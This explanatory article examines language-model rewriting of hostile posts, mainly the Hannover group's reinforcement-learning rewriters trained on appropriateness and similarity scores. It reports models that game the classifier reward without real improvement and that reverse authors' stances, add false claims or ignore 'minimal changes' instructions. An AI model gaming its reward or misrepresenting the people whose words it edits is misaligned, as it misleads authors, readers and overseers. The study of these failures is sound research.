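# Rewriting Social Media Posts with Language Models to Reduce Hostility and Polarisation

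## What it means to rewrite a post instead of removing it

Moderating a social media post by rewriting it means replacing some or all of its words to make it less hostile, while trying to keep its content, including the opinion it expresses. The new words come from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model can produce a full rewrite, which someone accepts or rejects as a whole, or an edit suggestion, which changes one span of text and which the author can accept or reject separately. The same words often convey both tone and opinion, so a rewrite can easily remove some of the opinion along with the hostility.

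### How platforms handle hostile posts

Most moderation starts after publication. Users or detection software flag a post, and then a moderator or another program decides what to do with it. Meta's *Taking action* describes three options for Facebook and Instagram, called remove, reduce and inform. The company deletes posts that break its rules, shows some borderline posts to fewer people, and puts warnings on some sensitive or misleading ones.

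The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, contains a similar list. It defines content moderation as detecting, identifying and addressing content that is illegal or breaks a platform's terms, and its examples are demotion, demonetisation, disabling access, removal and account suspension (Council of the European Union, 2022). Rewriting is not among them, although the list is open-ended and might cover it. The form on which platforms report their decisions doesn't list rewriting either. According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, a platform can mark a post as removed, disabled, demoted, age-restricted, closed to interaction, labelled or "other", so one that rewrote a user's words would presumably have to choose "other" and explain.

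Platforms filed about 3.8 billion of these reports in six months, by the European Commission's count as of September 2026, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. Only some of the reports concern hostile posts, since online marketplaces file them too. Automation at this scale also makes mistakes. Meta cut back its automated scanning in January 2025, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said this was because scanning for every violation had censored too much, as quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

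Removing toxic posts changes the mix of subjects on a platform, even when no post is removed by mistake. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, measured this on 5 million US political tweets. They turned each tweet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compared the distribution of embeddings before and after deleting toxic tweets. They measured toxicity, meaning rude, insulting or hateful language, with Google's Perspective tool. Its scores run from 0 to 1 and roughly estimate the share of users who would call a text toxic. Deleting everything above 0.8, about 3% of the tweets, distorted the distribution about as much as deleting 4 of 67 topics at random, which removed 6%. Deleting the same number of tweets at random had no such effect. The deletions affected insults against politicians most, but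 also removed many tweets about racism and the Black Lives Matter movement.

The distortion shrank when Habibi and colleagues had a language model rephrase the toxic tweets instead of deleting them. This is probably the best evidence for preferring rewriting to removal, but it applies to the collection of tweets as a whole. Some of the individual tweets they print were rephrased badly. One accused the Prophet Muhammad of specific crimes, and the rephrased version replaces the accusations with a statement that he is "described in various ways, including controversial ones". Another proposed putting several groups of people together on an island, and the rephrased version makes the same proposal with more polite names for some of the groups.

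### Where a rewrite can happen

The intervention most similar to rewriting is a warning before posting. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, introduced a "Kindness Reminder" that appears when a member is about to post a potentially hurtful comment and lets them edit it first (Nextdoor, 2019). According to the company's own figure, reported by TIME, people who see such prompts edit or withhold their text about a third of the time.

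Meta built its pre-posting warnings after a dispute over the phrase "cowardly bot". One Facebook user had called another this in an argument about protests in Russia, and Meta took the comment down. In 2021 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal and recommended telling users when a single phrase was the problem, so that they could repost without it. According to Meta's *Notifying Users Before Posting Potential Violations*, the company showed its warnings on more than 100 million pieces of content over 12 weeks in 2023, and users deleted their posts more than 20% of the time. When users delete a post, the opinion in it is lost unless they write it again. A language model can do that rewriting for them, and it can do so at three points.

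A language model can suggest a rewrite to the author before a post goes up. The author sees both versions and can refuse the new one. Nextdoor began testing this in May 2023, using OpenAI's ChatGPT to offer kinder wording for comments that trigger a Kindness Reminder (Nextdoor, 2023). The research tool in *DeMod* (2024) also explains why it marked the text as toxic before it offers a changed version.

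A platform can rewrite a post at publication, so that readers see words the author did not choose under the author's name. The rephrasing exercise of Habibi and colleagues in effect simulates this. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), who trained the first rewriter for inappropriate arguments, caution in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* that changing a writer's text without agreement may be ethically doubtful. L3S's *Defusing toxic online debates with AI* presents their work as a tool to help users write, which would mean using it before posting.

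Software can rewrite a post on the reader's screen, leaving the original in place and showing a milder version only to that reader. The system in *ProxyLLM* (2024) does this for customer support staff. A browser extension finds and hides potentially harmful text on the page, a small sentiment program decides which messages need restyling, and a language model's version replaces the original on screen. Nobody has built this for social media feeds, but the same mechanism would work on any web page.

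The stage at which a model rewrites a post determines who can catch its mistakes. Authors know what they meant, so they can notice a missing claim if the model suggests a rewrite before they post. Readers who see restyled text can notice only by checking the original. If a platform rewrites posts at publication without telling anyone, probably nobody checks.

### Inappropriate is wider than toxic

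A rewriter needs a broader target than the absence of insults. *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation* (Ziegenbein, Lange and colleagues, 2023) develops one from rhetoric and research on argument quality. It defines an argument as inappropriate if a flaw of emotion, commitment or clarity makes it unfit for its discussion. It defines flaws rather than an ideal in order to leave as much freedom of speech as possible. The taxonomy has 14 dimensions: inappropriateness itself, four core flaws and nine specific ones. Three annotators applied it to 2,191 English-language arguments, mostly from debate portals. The counts below include every argument that at least one annotator marked, and an argument can have several flaws.

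| Core flaw | Specific flaw | Meaning | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic emotions (594) | Excessive intensity | Emotions too strong for the issue | 402 |
| | Emotional deception | Emotional tricks to win, derail or end the discussion | 427 |
| Missing commitment (735) | Missing seriousness | Trolling, or adding nothing meaningful | 183 |
| | Missing openness | Rejecting opposing arguments out of hand | 658 |
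| Missing intelligibility (774) | Unclear meaning | Vague, ambiguous or implicit content | 459 |
| | Missing relevance | Drifting or switching to another issue | 508 |
| | Confusing reasoning | Claims and premises that do not connect | 174 |
| Other reasons (108) | Detrimental orthography | Errors that make the text hard to read | 77 |
| | Reason unclassified | Anything else | 32 |

Of the arguments, 1,182 were at least partly inappropriate. Toxicity in the ordinary sense falls mostly under toxic emotions, but that category also includes emotional deception, such as an appeal to pity that serves to shut down a debate, even if it is polite. The most common core flaw is missing intelligibility, which need not involve rudeness.

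The annotators found these judgements difficult. In 60% of cases, all three agreed on whether an argument was inappropriate. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.45 for inappropriateness overall but only 0.11 for missing openness, the most frequent specific flaw.

Some of these flaws take much more interference to remove than others. A rewriter can correct spelling or delete a swear word without changing the argument. But to make a closed-minded argument sound open, it has to add a concession the author never made or cut a dismissal the author intended. In their 2024 paper, Ziegenbein and colleagues let the model add and delete content across the whole argument because the problem may lie in the content itself.

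### One post, three rewrites

An invented post shows what is at stake:

> Only an idiot would want school uniforms. They cost poor families money, and nobody has shown they help anyone learn.

It has four parts that a rewrite could keep or lose. The stance is against school uniforms. There are two reasons, the cost to poor families and the lack of proof that uniforms help learning. The strength of the claim is high, with no "may" or "perhaps" anywhere. The attitude to opponents is contempt. Content preservation, the degree to which a rewrite keeps what the author was arguing, concerns the stance, the reasons and the strength. Only the contempt is a fair target. Here are three possible rewrites, also invented:

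- **Insult removed:** "There is no good reason to want school uniforms. They cost poor families money, and nobody has shown they help anyone learn."
- **Certainty weakened:** "School uniforms may not be the best idea. They can cost poor families money, and it is not clear that they help anyone learn."
- **Both sides endorsed:** "School uniforms can be expensive for poor families, and their effect on learning is uncertain. But they may also help pupils feel they belong, and both views deserve respect."

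The version with only the insult removed keeps the stance, both reasons and nearly all of the force, so an opponent of uniforms could endorse it without changing their mind. But readers no longer learn how angry the author is, and some authors would want them to know.

Weakening the certainty does damage that is easy to overlook, because both reasons still seem to be there. But the original's "nobody has shown" is a claim about the evidence, which an opponent could refute with one good study. The rewrite's "it is not clear" is closer to having no opinion, so it drops a position the author had taken at the risk of being wrong.

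The version that endorses both sides is the most courteous of the three, but it no longer opposes uniforms and it attributes to the author a reason in favour of them. Such rewrites also occur in practice. Some people who judged the Hannover model's output commented that it had reversed or neutralised the original stance, sometimes by changing a single word such as "not" and sometimes by adding counterarguments and concluding that different views matter. Ziegenbein and colleagues describe these cases as rare but think short arguments are especially at risk, since the model has less text to work with. This is a concern for social media, where most posts are short.

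### Two kinds of polarisation

People who hope softer posts will reduce polarisation may mean affective polarisation, which is dislike of people on the other political side, or ideological polarisation, which is the distance between the positions people hold or express. Either can change without the other. Two neighbours may disagree completely about school uniforms and get on well, or agree about nearly everything and despise each other's party.

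Removing "only an idiot" is meant to reduce affective polarisation. If it works, supporters of uniforms feel less insulted, though everyone still disagrees about uniforms. The rewrite that endorses both sides also makes the ideological distance appear smaller. But the author is as opposed to uniforms as before, so anyone who measured opinion from the rewritten posts would find agreement that does not exist.

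Platforms can also try to reduce polarisation without rewriting posts, by changing which ones people see. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a field experiment that gave 9,386 adult social media users either their normal feeds or one of five altered rankings. One of the five replaced political and social posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The experiment found statistically significant effects on three outcomes, including polarisation. Re-ranking cannot misquote authors, but it shows some authors' posts to fewer people.

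### Learning from scores instead of examples

Early work on automatic rewriting mostly dealt with single sentences. In 2018 Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues treated offensive language as a style transfer problem, which means changing how a text is written while keeping its content. Laugier and colleagues took a similar approach to toxic comments in 2021. In 2022 Logacheva and colleagues published toxic sentences paired with neutral paraphrases, so that a model could learn to detoxify text by imitating the pairs.

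Ziegenbein and colleagues (2024) found no such collection for whole arguments, with inappropriate arguments matched to improved versions. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) reports the same lack for individual edits. People can write such pairs, but slowly. For the 2024 paper, five hired writers produced 225 rewrites to compare with the model's. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, picked 35,537 inappropriate arguments out of existing collections, none of which needed a human rewrite.

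Reinforcement learning can use material like that because it needs only scores, not example rewrites. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule for choosing the next output, which here is the next word of the rewrite. Each completed rewrite gets a numerical score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and repeats this many thousands of times.

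The reward can come from human or machine feedback. With human feedback, people choose which outputs they prefer, and a second model is trained to predict those preferences and compute the reward. With machine feedback, existing classifiers or other models compute the reward directly. This is attractive for rewriting arguments because the classifiers already exist. The annotated arguments behind the taxonomy were enough to train one for appropriateness, and other researchers had already built programs that score semantic similarity, which is how close two texts are in meaning.

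Both scores are necessary because the appropriateness classifier takes only the rewrite as input. The version of the uniform post that endorses both sides would probably score very well on appropriateness, so only the similarity score could count against it. Another weakness of the appropriateness score is that it relies on labels from three annotators who often disagreed.

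## Training a rewriter with classifier scores

Ziegenbein and colleagues presented the first system for rewriting inappropriate arguments in August 2024. They combined an appropriateness score and a similarity score into one reward, and trained a language model to raise it. They used a 2023 model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and current models write far better. The reward is less dated, since the group's 2026 system, which suggests separate edits, still trains on both kinds of score. The 2024 system's most serious problem is how its reward weighs the two scores against each other, which a larger model would probably not fix.

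### Choosing a model to start from

Reinforcement learning makes a model's good outputs more likely, so the model must already produce some before this training begins. Researchers usually achieve this by first training the model on examples. Ziegenbein and colleagues had no paired examples, so they relied on a prompt, a written instruction to the model. They tested four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters (OPT, BLOOM, GPT-J and LLaMA). They ran each with the prompt alone, with 1, 4 or 9 example rewrites added to the prompt, and after instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions with suitable responses.

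Instruction tuning helped all four models. With a bare prompt, LLaMA turned 41% of inappropriate arguments into ones a classifier rated appropriate, and tuning raised this to 62%. Tuned BLOOM did slightly better on this measure, but tuned LLaMA stayed closer to the originals and had the best combined score, so it became the starting policy.

The models were prompted to make the argument more appropriate and to "make only minimal changes". This instruction stayed in the prompt throughout training, but some models ended up replacing nearly every word.

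### Finding arguments to practise on

The researchers drew training data from 73,703 arguments in two existing collections of online debate. They kept arguments of 10 to 220 words and dropped every topic that also appeared in the hand-labelled corpus behind the taxonomy, so that the model would not train on test topics. This left 49,417 arguments. An ensemble of five appropriateness classifiers labelled 35,537 of these as inappropriate, and the researchers trained the model only on those.

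Classifiers from the same family are used to select the training arguments, compute part of the reward and measure the result. Ziegenbein and colleagues separated these uses as far as they could. Each of the five classifiers was trained on a different portion of the corpus. Only one was used for the reward, and for each test argument the researchers used a classifier that had not been trained on it. But all five were trained on labels from the same three annotators, so they probably share some mistakes. A rewriter that exploits a mistake in one classifier may also score well on the others.

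### The similarity score

The similarity score was originally a tool for judging machine translation and image captions. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it to recognise paraphrases. Older scores count shared words or word sequences. When compared with "people like foreign cars", some of them rate "people like visiting places abroad" as more similar than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

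BERTScore starts by splitting both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model gives each token an embedding that depends on the words around it. The program then compares tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. When the original argument is the reference text and the rewrite is the candidate, the formulas are:

- recall = the average, over all tokens in the original, of the similarity to the closest token in the rewrite
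- precision = the average, over all tokens in the rewrite, of the similarity to the closest token in the original
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall falls when the rewrite leaves something out, and precision falls when it adds something. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range, even for unrelated sentences. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the average score *b* for a million random sentence pairs and rescaled each raw score as (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*). Unrelated texts then score around 0 and identical texts score 1. If *b* were 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.50. Ziegenbein and colleagues used this rescaled version.

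A higher BERTScore is always better when the reference is a good translation, but in rewriting the reference is the flawed original, so a perfect score means that the model has changed nothing. Deleting "only an idiot" from the invented post about school uniforms lowers the score, and so does deleting the point about poor families, so the score can't distinguish removing hostility from removing content the rewriter should keep. BERTScore also averages over all tokens, so a reversal of meaning that depends on one word may barely affect it.

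### The appropriateness score

Ziegenbein and colleagues published the appropriateness classifier with the taxonomy in 2023. It is nearly as accurate as a person when both are judged against the labels it learned from. Its F1 score for overall inappropriateness was 0.75, and individual annotators averaged 0.78. An F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.

Those labels are strict, since a partial objection from one annotator was enough to label an argument inappropriate. Only 540 of the 1,182 arguments labelled inappropriate were fully inappropriate. So a high score roughly means that nobody on a small panel would object at all, and a cautious statement with no clear position can get one.

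The classifier may also depend heavily on vocabulary. Ziegenbein and colleagues trained another version on arguments with the words shuffled, and it still reached 0.72. Nobody can follow an argument in that form, so most of the information needed to predict the labels must be in the choice of words. A rewriter could therefore raise its score by using the vocabulary of reasonable people, without making the argument more open-minded or better reasoned.

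### Weighing the two scores

The reward is a weighted average of the two scores. With *w* as the weight on similarity, the formula is:

reward = *w* × similarity + (1 − *w*) × appropriateness

The weight *w* ranges from 0, where only appropriateness counts, to 1, where only similarity counts. Ziegenbein and colleagues trained four versions of the model with different values of *w*.

Their paper is inconsistent about what its weight α applies to. In its formula, α is the weight on similarity, like *w* here. But the paper also lists α values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1 for models that, in that order, favour similarity, treat both scores equally, favour appropriateness and use appropriateness alone. Under the formula, α = 1 would ignore appropriateness completely. The appendix on training settings mentions only α = 0.5, which means the same either way. The listed values must be weights on appropriateness,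 because the model listed with α = 1 has the highest appropriateness and the lowest similarity of the four. The weights on similarity are therefore 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.

The weight determines what the model learns. Suppose a mild edit of a post scores 0.80 for similarity and 0.40 for appropriateness, while a strong rewrite scores 0.35 for similarity and 0.95 for appropriateness.

| Weight on similarity | Reward for mild edit | Reward for strong rewrite | Higher reward |
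|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.95 | Strong rewrite |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.71 | Strong rewrite |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Strong rewrite |
| 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.59 | Mild edit |

The mild edit scores 0.45 higher on similarity, and the strong rewrite scores 0.55 higher on appropriateness. The mild edit wins overall when *w* × 0.45 is greater than (1 − *w*) × 0.55, which happens when *w*, the weight on similarity, is above 0.55. Raising *w* towards 0.55 narrows the gap but still trains the model to produce the strong rewrite, while a small increase past 0.55 trains it to produce the mild edit instead.

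A high weight on similarity instead rewards the model for leaving the post unchanged. A copy has a similarity of 1, so its reward is at least *w*. At *w* = 0.6, one with an appropriateness score of 0.10 would get a reward of 0.64, the same as the mild edit.

### The penalty for drifting

The model does not train on this reward alone. Ziegenbein and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting policy:

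final reward = reward − β × log(*p* / *p*₀)

Here *p* is the probability the model in training gives to the rewrite it has just produced, and *p*₀ is the probability the starting model gives to the same rewrite. If the two are equal, the logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. The average of the logarithm over many rewrites is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. β sets the strength of the penalty.

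The formula follows the one Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. They included the penalty to discourage the model from settling on one kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. A reward model can be badly wrong about unfamiliar text, and a policy may learn to exploit such errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

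Experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggest the penalty may protect less than this implies. The experiments compared the training reward with a "gold" reward that represented true quality. The penalty made training level off earlier, but at any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without it. Stopping training early would have had much the same effect, although, according to the paper, this result may depend on the training settings.

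The penalty in the rewriting system was also weak, because β was only about 0.0019. If training makes a rewrite 1,000 times more likely than it was at the start, the penalty is about 0.013. The strong rewrite in the example leads by 0.05 at equal weights, so it would still be well ahead after the penalty. In theory, the policy with the highest final reward multiplies the starting odds between two outputs by *e*^(*d*/β), where *d* is their difference in reward. For a difference of 0.05, that is a factor of about 500 billion. Actual training stops well before that point, but the calculation shows why a small lead in reward can largely determine what the model writes.

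The penalty measures how much the trained model's behaviour differs from the starting model's. This may preserve some meaning indirectly, because the starting model makes fairly modest changes, but only the similarity score compares the rewrite with the author's post.

### How the model learns from a score

The reward arrives only when a rewrite is complete, but the model has to learn which tokens to choose along the way. Ziegenbein and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, an algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). For each training argument, the process is:

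1. The policy writes a rewrite one token at a time, choosing at random among the likely tokens so that it tries different wordings.
2. The classifiers score the finished rewrite, and the program subtracts the penalty for drifting.
3. A second model, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward the rest of the rewrite will bring. If a token leads to more reward than expected, it has a positive advantage.
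4. The program makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy begins its rewrite of the uniform post with "There is no good reason" instead of "Only an idiot", and the final reward is higher than the value model predicted. Training then makes the policy more likely to start that way.

Large updates can ruin a policy, so PPO limits them. Let ρ be a token's probability after the update divided by its probability before, and let *A* be its advantage. For each token, PPO maximises the smaller of two numbers:

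ρ × *A* and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*

The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest endpoint. If ε is 0.2, the objective stops increasing once an update makes a good token more than 1.2 times as likely, or a bad one less than 0.8 times as likely. This restricts each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change from the starting model, which the KL penalty discourages.

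Ziegenbein and colleagues trained each version for 25,000 steps, which took about two days on four A100 graphics processors. To save computation, they used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model fixed.

### Automatic results

The researchers tested the models on the 225 inappropriate arguments that the five hired writers had rewritten, 45 each. In the table, "made appropriate" is the share of arguments that the classifier accepted after rewriting, and "wording kept" compares the original and the rewrite word by word. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values are taken as a sign of fluency.

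| Version | Weight on similarity | Made appropriate | Similarity | Wording kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.621 | 0.620 | 0.394 | 38.08 |
| Appropriateness only | 0 | 0.960 | 0.253 | 0.048 | 21.26 |
| Appropriateness-heavy | 0.4 | 0.933 | 0.359 | 0.114 | 28.50 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.827 | 0.471 | 0.299 | 29.22 |
| Similarity-heavy | 0.6 | 0.373 | 0.808 | 0.731 | 44.41 |
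| Human rewrites | – | 0.773 | 0.391 | 0.180 | 56.23 |

The model trained only for appropriateness almost always produced rewrites that the classifier rated as appropriate, but it kept hardly any of the original wording, despite the KL penalty and the prompt's instruction to make minimal changes. The model trained with a heavy weight on similarity kept most of the wording but improved fewer arguments than the starting model did.

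The results also show a jump like the one in the worked example. Raising the weight on similarity from 0 to 0.5 lowered the share of texts made appropriate by 13 percentage points, and raising it to 0.6 lowered the share by another 45. If we treat the table's averages as the scores of two competing rewrites, the similarity-heavy model earns a higher reward than the equal-weights model once *w* exceeds 0.57, which is between the tested weights of 0.5 and 0.6.

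That calculation is rough, because the table counts accepted arguments and the reward uses the classifier's score for each one. The figures also changed when Ziegenbein and colleagues reran the 2024 models for their 2026 paper. The share of arguments made appropriate fell from 0.960 to 0.720 for the appropriateness-only model and from 0.827 to 0.551 for the equal-weights model. They attribute this to formatting requirements and call the differences slight, but the drops seem larger than that. With the new figures, the same calculation puts the crossing at 0.40. The large change between equal weights and a similarity-heavy reward appears in both runs, but nobody knows exactly where between those two settings the behaviour changes, or whether a weight such as 0.55 would produce a useful compromise.

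To test whether existing tools could do the job, the researchers also used CoEdIT, a general text-editing model, to paraphrase text and to make it more formal, neutral or polite. The classifier accepted only 30% to 36% of the results, which fits with the taxonomy, since it covers much more than politeness.

The equal-weights model scored highest on the researchers' combined automatic measure, with 0.237 against 0.175 for the human rewrites. This measure is the geometric mean of appropriateness, similarity and the inverse of perplexity. Perplexity probably made the human rewrites seem less fluent than they were, because people choose less predictable words than language models do. The human rewrites were the least fluent in the table by perplexity, but the people who later judged all six versions rated them second for fluency.

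### What readers thought of the rewrites

Ziegenbein and colleagues hired 15 native English speakers for two further studies. In the first, the annotators rated each rewrite from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, preservation of meaning and fluency, giving 4,050 judgments in total. In the second, they chose the better of two rewrites of the same argument, giving 8,775 judgments. A trial on 45 arguments had shown that about 40% of these comparisons produced nearly the same ranking as the full set, so the researchers collected judgments on only some of the possible pairs for most arguments. They then combined the choices into a ranking of the six versions, in which 1 is best.

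| Version | Appropriateness | Meaning | Fluency | Mean rank | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness only | 3.77 | 2.65 | 4.16 | 1.89 | 44.9% |
| Appropriateness-heavy | 3.50 | 2.96 | 3.77 | 2.43 | 29.3% |
| Human rewrites | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.82 | 3.18 | 19.6% |
| Equal weights | 3.15 | 3.38 | 3.34 | 4.01 | 2.7% |
| Starting model | 3.22 | 4.17 | 3.40 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| Similarity-heavy | 2.70 | 4.75 | 2.89 | 5.15 | 0.4% |

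Readers ranked the appropriateness-only model first, although they had rated it lowest for meaning. The whole ranking is almost the reverse of the ratings for meaning, with only the human rewrites and the equal-weights model, which had close ratings, out of order. Readers often disagreed, with a correlation of 0.31 between them, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the gap between mean ranks of 1.89 and 3.18 is large and is based on 225 arguments, with five readers for each choice.

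The instructions explain much of this result. They told readers to act as debate moderators, showed them an argument that another participant had marked as inappropriate, and explained at length what makes an argument inappropriate. Readers then chose which of two rewrites was better suited for a debate. The instructions included preserving the meaning in a short list of qualities of a good rewrite, but let readers decide how much it mattered. A reader could reasonably choose a calm, well-written paragraph over a faithful one that still contained an insult.

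Fluency probably contributed to readers' choices too. Many of the originals were full of spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences. The appropriateness-only model replaced nearly all of the text with its own prose, and readers rated it the most fluent of the six. The similarity-heavy model kept most of the mistakes and came last.

Readers also lose nothing when a rewrite changes the opinion in someone else's post, while the person who wrote it is misrepresented. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only the reader's side, and argue that moderation should put readers first because inappropriate content may harm them. That is a fair reason to ask readers whether a rewrite is pleasant to read, but it doesn't make their preferences a test of whether the rewrite is faithful. To test faithfulness, a study could ask the posts' authors whether they would still put their names to the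 text, or ask readers who have seen only the rewrite what the author believes.

Human feedback alone would therefore not solve the problem. If the preferences from this study became the reward, training would push the model towards the version that preserved the least meaning. What the judges are asked matters more than whether they are people or programs. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. They trained their judges to apply that standard and monitored how often the judges agreed with the researchers.

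Readers rated the equal-weights model lower than the untrained starting model on all three qualities. Its rating for meaning was 0.79 points lower, while the differences in appropriateness and fluency were small and may be noise. According to the classifier, training had raised the share of appropriate arguments from 62% to 83%. Readers' ratings showed no such improvement, and when readers compared rewrites in pairs, they only slightly preferred the trained model's. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to raise its classifier score in ways that people do not notice or value.

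### What happened to the authors' positions

The readers left about 2,000 voluntary comments. Ziegenbein and colleagues read those about the appropriateness-only model and found mostly praise for its calmer, clearer and more open arguments. They also found complaints about reversed or neutralised stances, which they call rare.

The examples in the paper's appendix suggest that the problem is more common. The appendix shows how each model rewrote five randomly selected arguments. In one, the writer opposes abortion even after rape and says the woman should give the child up for adoption. The appropriateness-heavy model reverses this stance, writing, "Every woman has the right to make this decision for herself." The appropriateness-only model's version removes the stance and instead calls for respect for each person's view and a decision made with medical professionals.

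Another author calls George W. Bush a "dumb Texan" and wants him and Tony Blair tried for war crimes, then executed or imprisoned. None of the five models removes the insult and keeps the accusation. The similarity-heavy model corrects one typing error and changes nothing else. The starting model improves the grammar but keeps the insult. The other three remove both the insult and the demand for a trial, and one of them, the appropriateness-only model, also adds the false claim that justice was served "with the German and British leaders".

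In a third case, the author argues that television is better than books because it carries live news. The appropriateness-heavy model changes the subject to computers and describes them as "more versatile than TVs". A fourth author writes that banning water bottles will be possible "until we get out of this recession", but probably left out a "not". The similarity-heavy model changes "until" to "once", and the equal-weights model changes "will" to "won't". The appropriateness-only model suggests considering a ban to reduce plastic waste, a reason the author never gave.

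The remaining argument compares abortion after rape to cutting off a broken arm because it brings back bad memories. The appropriateness-only model turns it into advice about therapy for survivors and doesn't mention abortion. In four of the five examples, this model either loses the author's position or changes it substantially. In the example about television, it still praises TV but drops the comparison with books. Five arguments are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the researchers say they chose them at random. Voluntary comments would miss many such changes, since readers had no particular reason to report them.

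These examples are hard to reconcile with *Polite with AI*, a public article from L3S, the research centre behind the work. In it, Ziegenbein says that the model improves appropriateness while "remaining surprisingly close to the original statement". That would be a fair description of the starting model, which readers rated 4.17 for meaning, but not of the version they liked best.

Ziegenbein and colleagues write that the system is "not meant for real-life applications yet", because it may not handle the complexity of real arguments. They did not study how often it invents information, and they say it is unclear how the classifier's errors affect the rewriter. They also expect that some posts have nothing to preserve, and think it may be better to remove an argument than to rewrite it if it consists of one offensive, off-topic sentence.

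## Training a model to suggest separate edits

The 2024 system produces full rewrites, so if a rewrite removes an insult but also drops a reason, the author can't accept one change without the other. In July 2026, Ziegenbein and colleagues published a system that suggests separate edits instead. It stays closer to the original text than the equal-weights version of the 2024 system does, but makes fewer arguments appropriate. When run repeatedly on its own output, it makes more arguments appropriate than that version does, but loses most of its advantage in staying close to the original.

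### How models and people edit

A program can recover edits from a full rewrite by comparing it with the original. Ziegenbein and colleagues found that these edits are often unusable one at a time, because models scatter changes that depend on each other. Suppose a model rewrites "They cost poor families money" as "Poor families pay for them". Both versions contain "poor families", so the program keeps those words and marks two edits, deleting "They cost" and replacing "money" with "pay for them". An author who accepts only the deletion gets "Poor families money", and one who accepts only the replacement gets "They cost poor families pay for them". A human editor would more likely replace the whole clause, which leaves a grammatical sentence whether or not the author accepts the edit.

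Models also tend to change the meaning more than people do. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after expert feedback, and the researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to three language models. As measured by embeddings, the students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in various directions. The models' revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's claim.

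### Three tests for each edit

The policy in the 2026 system is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its prompt defines the four core flaws from the taxonomy and includes one worked example. The model goes through the argument sentence by sentence. For each edit, it lists the words to replace, the replacement, and the flaw that justifies the change.

A program then applies each edit on its own and runs three tests. Ziegenbein and colleagues call an edit human-like if it passes all of them:

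- Similarity: an embedding model compares the sentence before and after the edit. The score must be above 0.6757, a threshold that 99% of human edits meet.
- Fluency: a classifier judges whether the edited sentence reads at least as well as the original.
- Pattern: a small language model judges whether the sequence of kept, deleted, added and substituted words resembles human editing. The threshold again lets 99% of human edits through.

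The human edits come from IteraTeR, a collection of 172,692 changes that people made to Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and Wikinews stories. "Human-like" therefore means similar to these edits, few of which can have been meant to calm an angry post. Some are also labelled as changing the meaning, and the paper doesn't mention excluding them when setting the similarity threshold.

The fluency test is the hardest to pass, and it also makes the edits independent. The program applies each edit alone, so an edit that makes only half a change, leaving text such as "Poor families money", should fail. To train the classifier, Ziegenbein and colleagues used human edits that improved fluency as good examples and the same edits in reverse as bad ones. The classifier was still not reliable enough, so they added 9,519 judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They preferred a classifier that rejects some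 good edits to one that accepts bad ones. In testing, 88% of the edits it accepted were fluent.

The pattern test can't detect changes in meaning because its model receives only the operations, not the words. It therefore treats replacing "big" with "large" the same as replacing "will" with "won't". Only the similarity test checks meaning, and its threshold is lenient. An edit that changes "nobody has shown" to "it is not clear that" would probably pass all three tests.

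### The reward for a list of edits

The reward combines the tests with the appropriateness classifier from 2023:

reward = 0.5 × share of edits that pass + 0.5 × appropriateness of the argument after applying the edits that pass

If no edit passes, the appropriateness part is 0. Suppose the model suggests four edits to a post and three of them pass. The program applies those three, and the classifier gives the edited post a score of 0.6. The reward is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.675. If the model had left out the edit that failed, the reward would have been 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. A drastic change that fails the tests can't raise the reward by making the argument more appropriate, because the program never applies it.

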